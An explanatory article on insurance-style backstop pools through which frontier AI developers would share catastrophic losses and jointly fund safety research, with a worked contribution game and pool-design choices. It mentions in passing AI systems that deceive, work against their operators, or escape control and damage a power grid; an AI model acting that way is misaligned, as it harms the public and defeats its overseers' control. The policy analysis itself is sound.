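# Insurance-style backstop pools for funding shared AI safety work

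## What a backstop pool is and why one is proposed for AI

In a backstop pool, several companies jointly cover losses that none of them could pay alone. In the versions that lawyers and insurers have proposed for artificial intelligence (AI), the members would be frontier developers, the handful of companies that build the most capable AI systems. The pool would also spend part of its income on research and testing that lower every member's risk. Shipowners and nuclear plant operators have long insured one another in similar ways. As of October 2026, no frontier AI developers are known to have formed such a pool, so the case for one rests on argument and on the record of those older industries.

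### One developer and a $100 billion loss

Suppose five identical developers each have a 1% chance every year of causing a catastrophe that does $100 billion of damage, and each could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt. If one of them causes the catastrophe and a court orders it to pay for everything, it pays $20 billion and goes bankrupt. The victims, or the taxpayers who help them, bear the remaining $80 billion in losses.

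The numbers are made up, but disasters of that size do happen. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, as one yardstick. Purely digital events have so far cost less. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion worldwide and the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage at tens of billions. Both papers also mention the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than any pool of companies could pay.

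Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable. The developer in the invented example is judgment-proof for damages above $20 billion. Friedman concludes that victims will receive too little, and that a developer that considers only its own money will spend too little on prevention, because preventing the catastrophe is worth $20 billion to the developer but $100 billion to society as a whole.

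If the five developers formed a pool and each stood behind the others with everything it had, the group could barely raise the $100 billion. Doing so would bankrupt the whole industry, so a real pool would need lower limits and an outside backer. Even then, the victims would have more than $20 billion to draw on. Less obviously, the pool would change the incentives of the four developers that did nothing wrong. Without a pool, a rival's carelessness does them little harm beyond a share of the public backlash. As members, they would have to help pay for the damage, so they would have a reason to ask how the rival tests its models and to help it test them better.

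A well-known drawback of sharing losses is moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else bears part of their losses, as when a driver with full theft cover stops locking the car. Friedman replies that a judgment-proof company already behaves like that driver, with the public as its insurer. Sharing the losses among developers moves the cost from the public to rivals, who understand the technology and have money at stake. This is a convincing answer about who pays, but it does not establish that developers would take more care overall. That depends on how much of one another's work they can see and whether they can act on it.

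### Why the same body would pay for safety research

Much of the work that makes AI systems safer is a public good, meaning that one party's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to shut anyone out. Every developer that reads about a published method for detecting dangerous behavior in a model can benefit from it. This invites free-riding, which means benefiting from shared safety work, or from others' caution, without contributing, as when a developer adopts a rival's published method and funds no research of its own. Trout argues that this leaves safety research chronically underfunded, because the company that does the research bears the whole cost while its competitors take much of the benefit.

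He sees the same problem with the industry's reputation. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back for a generation, even for operators that had run their plants well. An equally notorious AI accident would hurt all developers, so each benefits from the others' caution but would prefer that they pay for it.

An insurer can change this calculation, which Trout illustrates with a street of houses. A fireproof wall protects both the house that has it and the houses next door. The owner pays for the wall but considers only the benefit to their own house, so many worthwhile walls never get built. A company that insures most of the street pays for the damage wherever the fire spreads, so it takes nearly all of the benefit into account and may find it profitable to subsidize the wall. Trout also cites fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, who encouraged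 brick construction and improved firefighting equipment; property insurers, who later paid for standards and certification of electrical goods; and American car insurers, who funded crashworthiness ratings after the Second World War.

In these cases, the insurers had many customers and a steady stream of claims to learn from. A pool for frontier AI would have only a few members and, with luck, no catastrophes. An insurer with a million car policies can predict next year's claims quite well because the accidents average out, but five developers are too few for that. Trout concedes that pooling is not very effective for such rare and enormous losses. His case for insurance rests more on prevention than on compensation. He argues that an insurer with serious money at risk can control its losses only by studying how a catastrophe might happen, monitoring its policyholders and insisting on safeguards.

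Paying losses and funding shared safety work are separate jobs that separate bodies could do. For example, a conventional insurer could pay claims while developers ran a joint laboratory. The proposals combine the two jobs because a body that pays for losses saves money when they are prevented, and because its regular income can fund research without any single developer having to volunteer the money. The combination involves some tension, since money spent on research is no longer available to victims.

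A more troubling objection is that insurers want to reduce what they pay, and they can do that without preventing harm. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, to whom Trout's article replies, doubt that liability insurers will price cover for AI safety risks in ways that make companies reduce those risks. Trout himself reports that in cyber insurance, insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers after a breach who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, so as not to create evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's legal exposure, but nobody learned from the incident. He thinks only public policy can fix this, through disclosure rules and liability that does not require proof of negligence. The pool's two jobs are therefore linked only where the law makes harm expensive and hard to hide.

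Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that certifies and insures AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). He says he finished the underlying research before joining and that the company did not pay for it.

### Who could own and run a pool

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by the parties it insures. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers some of the risks of American nuclear plants, is a mutual. Friedman points out that many of the largest US law firms belong to mutuals for professional liability even though they compete fiercely for clients. In a mutual of AI developers, members would pay premiums based on their activity and risk, and no single member would control the board.

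The obvious alternative for a rich company is a pure captive, an insurer that the company owns and that insures only that company. According to Trout, Google and Microsoft already use them. But captives don't support shared research or help the industry's common reputation, and smaller developers that could not afford one would have to go uncovered or pay very high premiums.

If developers would not form a mutual, a government could require them to carry catastrophe cover and press insurers to supply it through a joint underwriting association, in which several insurers jointly cover a risk that the ordinary market refuses. American Nuclear Insurers does this for another part of the nuclear industry's risk. Trout expects this compulsory approach to lead to higher premiums and worse relations between the insurer and the insured.

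The pool's operator has to account for adverse selection, the tendency of insurance to attract the customers most likely to claim. If the pool charged every developer the same fee, the most careful developers would subsidize the most reckless and might leave. A government backstop, a public promise to pay losses beyond the limit of private insurance and the pool, may also be needed. The United States created one for terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Insurers had restricted or stopped offering terrorism cover, and large construction projects had stalled because banks would not lend without it, so the government provided subsidized insurance and reinsurance (insurance for insurers).

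### What developers can insure in late 2026

A pool would be unnecessary if developers could buy enough insurance. The AI developer Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity or expertise to insure harm on the scale of a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review, which quotes the registration statement for the company's initial public offering. Anthropic added that it might fail to obtain cover for certain AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies have an incentive to emphasize risks in such documents, because an investor cannot easily sue over a risk that was disclosed, but the limits on the insurance market support the warning.

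Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells a policy against AI model errors that pays up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by the Hindustan Times. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, likewise found in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that specialist policies top out at $25 million to $50 million per customer. A $50 million policy would cover one two-thousandth of the loss in the invented example. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that cover worth billions of dollars "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", though the largest developers are willing to buy it and can afford it.

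Developers can combine several policies, and OpenAI has evidently obtained more than $50 million of cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relays an October 2025 Financial Times report that the company had secured about $300 million for emerging AI risks, and CSIS gave roughly the same figure in September 2026. At the time of the Financial Times report, OpenAI was also considering setting aside some of its investors' money, about $60 billion in all, as self-insurance, and Anthropic was already using its own resources toward a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Self-insurance of this kind helps with lawsuits of ordinary size, but it does not address the judgment-proof problem, because the developer still cannot pay for harms that exceed its own resources.

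Ordinary business policies are getting narrower, at least on paper. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the independent insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, quotes a definition broad enough to cover any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage.

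These counts overstate how much cover has disappeared. A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI risks, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. The insurer AIG told the Journal that it adopts Verisk's forms automatically. Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI risks would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to use other insurers if one did.

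The more common response among insurers has been to leave AI losses unaddressed in their policies. For RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined incident databases, lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. According to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026), they sorted insurers into those that cover AI losses, those that exclude them and those whose policies are silent, and put most of the market in the silent group. They identified the excluders directly from filings but inferred the silent group by elimination, so its size is less certain. A policyholder with silent cover may find out only in court whether AI losses are covered, and the insurer may be carrying a risk it never charged for.

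RAND also describes five mechanisms through which AI could produce accumulation losses, which are many claims from a single cause across different kinds of policy. Accumulation losses matter more for a backstop pool than today's low limits do. Insurers stay solvent because their customers' misfortunes mostly come at different times, but thousands of businesses now depend on the same few AI models, and CSIS warns that one model's failure could set off thousands of claims at once. The economist Martin Eling makes a similar distinction in a study summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. To him, operational errors with clear causes and limited losses look insurable, but failures that strike many organizations together and extreme scenarios with little history look much harder to insure.

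The most quoted estimate of what such an event might cost comes from AIUC, which sells AI insurance and stands to gain if companies worry about being without it. Its report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, co-written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, puts the direct damage from a severe AI event at around $100 billion. Wider losses could reach trillions if insurers then withdrew cover and businesses held back from using AI. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, notes that the figure is a scenario, not a forecast. It comes with no probability that a pool could use to set a price. Some people in the industry told the Financial Times that the warnings were overblown and served to promote new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The AIUC report also claims that more than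 90% of insurers' exposure sits in silent cover. The broker Aon gives the same figure, but an Aon executive co-wrote the report, so the two may be a single estimate.

Insurance for everyday AI failures will probably grow. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the insurer Cowbell plans to start selling a policy in January 2027 for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. A $100 billion loss would still be many times larger than those limits, and the report treats catastrophes from frontier AI as a separate problem that needs its own instruments.

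### Where the proposals came from

The idea of a pool grew out of a broader argument for requiring AI developers to carry insurance. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* called for compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, together with strict liability, under which a company pays for some harms whether or not it was negligent. In 2024, Trout proposed that the government indemnify developers in return for fees based on their risk, and use the fees to match what developers spend on safety research. In October 2025, Friedman proposed making all frontier developers legally liable for whatever a bankrupt member of the industry could not pay.

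Several more proposals followed in 2026. Trout's January article argued for a mutual, with a joint underwriting company as the fallback. The same month, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposed catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* used as its model the Protection and Indemnity Clubs, through which shipowners have covered one another's liabilities since 1855. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* listed a mutual of frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops among several possible remedies. In September, CSIS recommended that Congress prepare, but hold in reserve, a layered federal backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on liability for nuclear accidents.

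The proposal closest to a full backstop pool appeared on September 22. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) argues for a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research and development. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, so much of the advocacy for a developers' mutual comes from people at one company with an interest in the AI insurance market, although Friedman arrived at a similar arrangement from liability law and Afroze from shipping.

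## How much free-riding a pool has to overcome

A pool that funds shared safety work is useful only if it raises more money for that work than developers would spend without it. How much more it needs to raise depends on how much of a catastrophe's cost each developer expects to bear and on how far research lowers the risk. A simple game based on the invented example assigns values to both factors.

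### The contribution game

Assume that at most one of the five invented developers causes its $100 billion catastrophe in any year. At 1% each, the industry's combined risk is 5%, and the expected damage (the average over many years) is $5 billion a year. If the developers together spend G dollars a year on shared safety research, the research multiplies each one's accident probability by exp(−G / $500 million), so every $347 million of annual spending halves the risk. The $500 million is also invented, because nobody knows what it would cost to halve the risk of a real AI catastrophe.

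Without a pool, a developer pays only if it causes the catastrophe, and then only the $20 billion it can afford. Its expected loss is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million a year. The first dollar of research reduces that loss by 40 cents ($200 million divided by $500 million), and each later dollar reduces it by less, so no developer has a financial reason to spend anything. The cost to society therefore stays at $5 billion a year.

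The same first dollar would save society $10. The developer's return is 25 times lower because it pays for only a fifth of the damage it causes, and four-fifths of the accidents that the research prevents would have happened at its rivals.

Now suppose the five developers share every loss equally, but each still decides for itself what to spend on research. Each member pays $20 billion whoever causes the catastrophe, so each expects to lose 5% of $20 billion, or $1 billion a year. The first dollar of research now saves a member $2 in expected losses. Members keep spending until the last dollar saves them only $1, which happens once the risk has halved. Total spending is therefore $500 million × ln 2, or about $347 million. The yearly cost to society falls to about $2.85 billion, which is $2.5 billion in expected damage plus the $347 million spent on research.

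This improvement comes from the members taking over the $80 billion that victims and taxpayers would otherwise have borne, rather than from sharing as such. If the members shared only the $20 billion that the developer at fault could have paid anyway, each would pay $4 billion per catastrophe and expect to lose 5% of that. This is the same $200 million as before, so they would again spend nothing on the extra research.

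Finally, suppose the members together set a binding research budget. They now consider the whole $5 billion of expected damage, so the first dollar saves them $10 in total. They spend $500 million × ln 10, or about $1.15 billion, which cuts the risk to a tenth of its original level. The yearly cost falls to about $1.65 billion. Because the members together bear all the damage, this budget is also the best for society.

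Sharing losses therefore removes part of the underfunding, and a binding joint decision removes the rest. Voluntary spending inside the pool reaches only 30% of the ideal amount, but it achieves nearly two-thirds of the possible savings because the first research dollars do the most good. A binding decision without shared losses would do no better. If five developers ran a joint laboratory with compulsory dues but each bore its own losses, they would have combined expected losses of $1 billion and would also spend only $347 million. This is the best reason in the game for having one body both share losses and make binding decisions about research spending.

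### Unequal members and less effective research

Real developers differ in size. Suppose one large member agrees to bear 40% of every loss and the other four bear 15% each, and each member again decides how much to spend. The large member expects to lose $2 billion a year if nobody does any research, so it is willing to fund research up to a total of $693 million. Each small member would stop once the total reached $203 million. The large member's spending already exceeds that, so the small members pay nothing.

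The economist Hal Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that when safety depends on everyone's combined effort, the participant with the most to gain per dollar does all the work and the others free-ride. If the members are identical, his model determines the total they spend but not how they split it, so one member could end up paying the whole amount.

The unequal pool has twice the research budget of the equal pool, and the total yearly cost falls to $1.94 billion. But its small members have little reason to want a binding decision. In the equal pool, even a member that had been free-riding would gain from one, since its yearly cost would fall from $500 million to $330 million. In the unequal pool, a small member expects to pay about $188 million a year while it free-rides, but would pay about $248 million under a binding budget that divided all costs in proportion to losses.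 Four of the five members would vote against that budget unless the large member took on more than its proportional share.

Adding members widens the gap. Varian finds that as a group of identical participants grows, voluntary effort stays constant while the ideal amount rises. If ten of the invented developers shared losses, each would pay half as much per catastrophe but catastrophes would be twice as likely, so each would still expect to lose $1 billion. They would still spend $347 million in total, but the ideal budget would rise to about $1.5 billion.

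The answer also depends on how well the research works. In the table, there are again five equal developers, but the invented cost of halving the risk varies. Each cell shows yearly research spending, with the total yearly cost to society in brackets.

| Cost of halving the risk | No pool | Losses shared, spending voluntary | Losses shared, spending binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $69 million | $69 million ($2.57 billion) | $230 million ($0.73 billion) | $391 million ($0.49 billion) |
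| $347 million | $0 ($5 billion) | $347 million ($2.85 billion) | $1.15 billion ($1.65 billion) |
| $1.39 billion | $0 ($5 billion) | $0 ($5 billion) | $1.83 billion ($3.83 billion) |

When research is cheap and effective, developers fund some of it even without a pool, and sharing losses achieves most of what is possible. Above about $693 million per halving, sharing losses achieves nothing by itself, and no member will voluntarily fund any research. The research is still worth its cost to society until a halving costs about $3.5 billion.

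A real pool would need to cap what members owe, which has a similar effect. In the original example, a cap of $10 billion or less would end voluntary spending, because a member's first dollar of research would save it a dollar at most. With a $10 billion cap, members who made a binding decision would still spend about $805 million. The binding decision is therefore likely to matter more in a real pool than in the original example.

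The game may make developers look too careless because it treats bankruptcy as a $20 billion loss, when the owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. If the owners of an invented developer stood to lose more than $50 billion in total, they would fund some research even without a pool. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the wish to survive can make companies more careful than they need to be. The model predicts the opposite for a company that is more likely to fail through poor profits than through an accident, because spending on safety brings that failure closer. Trout thinks the leading AI start-ups are probably in this position, since falling behind competitors threatens them sooner than a rare catastrophe does.

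### When the best or the weakest effort decides

So far we have assumed that a dollar of research does the same good whoever spends it. This is roughly true of published research, where many small findings add up and anyone can use them, but other safety work is different. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished the ordinary case, in which contributions add up, from best-shot cases, in which only the largest contribution counts, and weakest-link cases, in which only the smallest does. Varian illustrates all three with a city's defenses. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined work of its builders or on its height at the lowest point, and if the city has several walls, only the highest one may matter.

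A breakthrough in safety research is close to the best-shot case, where only the best attempt counts. Once one team has found a reliable way to detect deception in a model, a second team's weaker method adds little. If two members each spend $200 million on separate attempts, the pool benefits from only one $200 million project. Each member would rather wait for someone else to try, and Hirshleifer finds that underfunding is worse here than when contributions add up. Varian, who ignores differences in income, finds it equally bad in the two cases. In both, it makes sense for everyone to pay the team that can do the work most cheaply. But when nobody knows which approach will succeed, as is common in research, several attempts may be worth the duplication.

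Security is closer to the weakest-link case. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one company's strong security gives limited protection if its competitors release systems that attackers can exploit. They do not measure this effect, but it is plausible because someone who wants to misuse a powerful model needs only one poorly defended copy.

Free-riding works differently for security spending, where the lowest spender determines everyone's risk, because a member cannot rely on anyone else's effort. Suppose the five invented developers share losses equally. To keep the cost comparable, assume that the risk halves when each of them spends $69 million, or $347 million in total. If four members each spend $230 million, the fifth does best to match them, because spending less would raise the risk for the whole pool, itself included. Together they spend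 $1.15 billion, the ideal amount, without any binding budget. Varian proves more generally that any number of identical participants can reach the ideal level of safety by themselves.

The members can also settle at any lower level of spending. If one member spends nothing, the other four are wasting their money and will stop too. The problem is then trust, so a pool could help most by letting members see what the others are doing.

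Having members of unequal size makes security worse, although it made research better. If one member bears 40% of the losses and the others bear 15% each, the small members will stop at about $200 million each. The large member would be willing to spend $300 million, but it gains nothing by spending more than the others, so it might do better to pay for their security. Varian also finds that when costs vary, groups that depend on their weakest member become less reliable as they grow, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very expensive. If some developers refuse to join the pool, one of them can be the group's weakest member.

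Members may also hide how expensive security is for them. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"*, study a weakest-link group in which each participant knows only its own costs. Even the best stable outcome falls short of what the group could achieve. A pool could reduce this problem by inspecting its members, if they allow it.

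The order in which developers commit also matters. According to Varian, when safety depends on the sum of contributions, taking turns never produces more safety than deciding at the same time and sometimes produces less, because whoever goes first can announce a budget of zero and leave the funding to others. In the weakest-link case, taking turns helps because the first developer to commit can choose a high level and expect the rest to follow, as long as none of them cares much less about the outcome than the first does. Public pledges may therefore work better for security than for research budgets.

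Varian also concludes that, in the weakest-link case, making a party pay for accidents regardless of fault is generally not enough to produce the right level of effort, and that a court has to set a standard of care and make those who fall below it pay. This is in tension with Trout's preference for liability without proof of negligence. The two approaches could perhaps coexist if the law held developers liable without fault while the pool required members to meet a minimum security standard.

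Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had participants contribute one after another under all three rules. Their results strongly supported the prediction that free-riding would be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. They also observe that people free-ride far less in practice than traditional theory predicts. Laboratory behavior probably does not carry over directly to company budgets, but this observation is a good reason not to take the game's prediction of zero spending literally.

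### Whether AI safety research is underfunded now

Real developers do spend money on safety. Trout gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. Developers have refined this method extensively, partly because it makes their products better. He also expects them to invest heavily in preventing models from stating falsehoods, since the company that solved this would win customers from its rivals. A pool has little free-riding to overcome when safety work also improves the product.

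Trout is concerned with exploratory research into rare catastrophes. Economists have found that ideas and algorithms spill over to competitors more easily than machines or buildings do, and that early research spills over more than small improvements to a known method. A company also has to pay for such research in advance, however much it later sells, and in a crowded market it has fewer sales from which to recover the expense. Trout sees plenty of room for this kind of work because the relevant fields are so young. His examples include methods for safely using an AI system that might be working against its operators, and tests for dangerous capabilities.

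Trout infers from how research markets usually behave that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply, but he does not estimate how much money is missing. The closest thing to direct evidence in his article is a survey of machine learning experts by Grace and colleagues, in which 70% said that safety research should have a higher priority, up from 68% a year earlier. When another version of the question included more everyday problems, such as biased decisions, among its examples of safety research, the same share of respondents wanted more of it, but fewer wanted "much more." Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks in particular are neglected.

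The survey shows that many experts would like more safety research, but it cannot show why there isn't more. Spillovers are one possible explanation and the rush to release models is another. Trout's other evidence fits the second better. He cites reports of companies hurrying their tests for dangerous capabilities or running them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. A shared research fund would help with spillovers, but it would not by itself slow the rush to release models.

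Evidence from other industries is also inconclusive. If competition discourages companies from spending on safety that benefits outsiders, concentrated industries should control their pollution better than competitive ones. Trout reports that a 1986 study by Farber and Martin found this pattern and that later work contradicted it. He considers the research too sparse to support confident conclusions.

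His proposed remedy nevertheless fits the contribution game well. He argues that a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes through a single mutual would force them into a joint research venture. The mutual would capture the spillovers and spread the upfront cost across the industry. This is close to the binding decision in the game, with the government imposing it. Public money could also fill part of the gap without such a law, through research grants or matching schemes such as quadratic funding, which gives a project more public money when it has more separate contributors.

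### When customers share the cost of safety

Companies that build products on an AI model also suffer when it misbehaves, so they might help pay to make it safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market with one provider of a large language model and several competing businesses that use it. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice.

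The provider first decides how much safety training to do, which benefits all of its customers. Each business then negotiates a fee for using the AI model and can do further safety training, which benefits only itself, before competing for sales. The two sides never bargain over safety directly. The provider cares about safety only because a safer AI model earns it a higher fee, and in the main version of the economic model the businesses bear the whole cost of accidents.

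In equilibrium, the businesses generally do more safety training than would maximize the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its competitors, so part of its gain comes at their expense. The provider may do too little, because it has already paid for its training when negotiations begin and then receives only part of the value the training created. How much this matters depends on the provider's bargaining power and on how useful its general training is for each customer's task. For example, suppose the provider charges by subscription and captures half of the value, while customers still do some training themselves. If the usefulness of the provider's training grows with the square root of the amount, it will do about a quarter of the training that would be best for industry profits.

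The customers would be willing to pay for more safety work if they acted together, but they can't because each negotiates its fee separately. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem, and it resembles the gap between voluntary and binding spending in the contribution game. One of his suggestions is to subsidize the provider's safety work and recover part of the money by taxing the participants. This is similar to a pool that collects contributions and spends them on shared research, except that customers would also contribute. In his model, minimum safety requirements also raise investment, but they reduce profits, and very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market.

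The model is purely theoretical and leaves out catastrophic risks. It covers frequent, smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. It also assumes that the businesses are similar and that none can use AI to drive the others out of the market. So it cannot be used to estimate how much catastrophe research developers are failing to fund, and the finding that competing businesses do plenty of safety training may not apply to rare disasters that customers hardly consider when they choose a product.

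Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the businesses to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and nobody's safety investment or profit changes. New liability gives everyone more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the market less profitable, which reduces the return on safety training. Investment rises if most of the added cost comes from accidents that more training can prevent, but it may fall if most of the cost comes from accidents that training can do little to prevent.

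## Choosing which losses the pool covers and who pays each layer

In the contribution game, every catastrophe costs $100 billion and everyone agrees on who caused it. In practice, losses would vary and fault could be disputed, so the founders of a real pool would have to decide which harms it covers, what has to happen before it pays, how much the developer at fault pays first, and who pays once the pool reaches its limit. These decisions also affect how much research the members will fund.

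### Which harms to cover

Existing proposals differ on whether a pool should pay for everyday failures or disasters. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers. Every frontier developer would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb "recurring, non-catastrophic losses," and the federal government would reinsure rare, extreme events. Afroze also focuses on everyday harms, such as discriminatory hiring and faulty diagnoses, and wants separate pools for finance, human resources and health care, with both sellers and users of AI systems as members. Friedman's arrangement would cover only catastrophic damage.

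A pool that covers everyday losses would be easier to run, because regular claims would show which failures are common and what they cost. But it would do little for research into catastrophes. Large developers can already pay for most everyday losses and have commercial reasons to prevent them. In Stetler's scheme, the savings from preventing a catastrophe would go mainly to the government, which would otherwise pay for the damage. A pool meant to fund catastrophe research therefore has to bear a substantial part of the cost of catastrophes.

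The rules also have to define damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the attacks of September 11 cost about $150 billion in today's money, including $14 billion for lives lost and $42 billion for property. Most of the rest was business lost because people were afraid. A pool that covered only deaths and property would have owed $56 billion, rather than about $150 billion if it had covered every economic consequence. The narrow definition makes a limit easier to set, but a hotel that lost its guests would have no claim on the pool.

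Deciding whether to cover deliberate misuse is harder. The same report warns that insurers will always struggle to price or control crimes committed with AI, as they have with cyberattacks. Excluding misuse would make the pool much cheaper, but it would also exclude biological weapons and attacks on power grids, which are among the dangers Friedman has in mind. A pool could instead cover misuse and require its members to maintain safeguards, since developers have a lot of influence over how easily criminals can use their models.

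If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or collect, so the prospect of paying afterward cannot influence a developer that thinks only about money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* accepts that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggests that covering risks correlated with it may help control them. For example, precautions against an AI system that escapes its operators and damages a power grid might also work against one that could do far worse. This is plausible for some precautions, but not all. Better backup generators would reduce the pool's losses from a grid failure without making extinction less likely.

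Only charges paid beforehand can affect how a developer handles the part of the risk that no payment can cover. One option is a yearly contribution that rises with the developer's estimated chance of causing an existential disaster, even though the pool will never receive a claim for one. For example, if a developer had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, a charge equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion a year, which the pool could spend on research. Nobody can estimate such a probability with confidence, so the charge would be largely a matter of judgment.

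Another option is to charge developers for near misses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* summarizes the view of the law professor Gabriel Weil, who wants larger punitive damages after a near miss so that a developer pays for the disaster it risked as well as the harm it did. Other scholars would limit or ban punitive damages to make liability easier to insure. A pool could partly satisfy both sides by leaving punitive damages to the developer that incurred them. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have.

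### The event that triggers payment

Unclear wording can delay a payment for years. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought in court over about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack, which the insurers argued fell under a policy exclusion for acts of war. They settled only in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was to hear the case. CSIS concludes from this dispute that a law creating an AI backstop should specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who certifies that the event qualifies. The secretary of the treasury certifies events under the American terrorism program.

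Certification is harder for AI than for nuclear power because the path from cause to harm is less clear. The newsletter writer Aashish Reddy points out that anyone can trace radiation to the reactor that released it, but a model's answers might contribute to a biological attack through several intermediate steps. He suggests transparency rules, so investigators can reconstruct what happened, and legal presumptions in favor of the victims. In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes making the developer's liability strict and exclusive, meaning all claims would go to the developer even if other companies in the supply chain had contributed. The developer could usually still try to recover money from those companies.

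Exclusive liability does not settle who is liable when models from two developers cause a disaster together, a problem a reader raised in the comments on AI Frontiers' proposal for catastrophe bonds. If both developers are members, this matters less to the victims because the pool would pay either way, but the members would still have to agree on who owes the first part of the loss. Under Afroze's proposal, victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then recover money from any member whose negligence had caused the harm. That should work well for moderate claims, but after the hypothetical $100 billion catastrophe the pool could recover at most $20 billion.

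A pool could also avoid the question of fault by paying after a measurable event. The AI Frontiers article, by Weil and Daniel Reti, compares three triggers for catastrophe bonds that would work equally well for a pool. A court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment but might occur without a catastrophe or fail to occur during one. Using the industry's total losses from AI as the trigger avoids disputes about responsibility but weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. Weil and Reti suggest combining triggers. A measurable event could move the money into escrow until a court confirmed liability. This would protect the money but would not get it to victims any sooner.

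Even when the cause is clear, the pool has to decide how many events took place. Suppose a faulty model causes $3 billion of damage at each of ten companies, and the developer must pay the first $10 billion of every event. If the pool treats the damage as one event, the developer pays $10 billion and the other members pay $20 billion. If it treats each company's damage as a separate event, no event reaches $10 billion, so the developer owes the full $30 billion and the other members owe nothing. The developer can pay only $20 billion and goes bankrupt. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers consider specifying in the contract when several losses count as one.

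### How much the developer at fault pays first

The retention is the part of a loss that the developer at fault must pay before the pool pays anything. Friedman's proposal for "shared residual liability" has a very high retention, since the other frontier developers pay only what the one at fault cannot. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. He bases the proposal on American state guaranty funds, in which insurers pay toward the obligations of a failed insurer. The developers could then form a mutual insurer to cover their new liability.

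Friedman considers four rules for when the other developers, or peers, start paying. Suppose one of the invented developers causes $15 billion of damage and can afford to pay $20 billion. Under an exhaustion rule, the peers pay only when the developer at fault has nothing left, so they would pay nothing. Under a fixed-sum rule, the peers pay everything above a set amount. If that amount were $10 billion, they would pay $5 billion.

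The third rule sets the retention as a percentage of what the developer at fault can pay. At 50%, the result here would be the same as under the fixed sum, but the two rules give different results when developers grow or shrink. A developer that could afford $200 billion would still pay only the first $10 billion under the fixed sum, but $100 billion under the percentage rule. One that could afford only $6 billion would go bankrupt before it reached the fixed sum, and the victims would be $4 billion short unless the peers also agreed to fill that gap.

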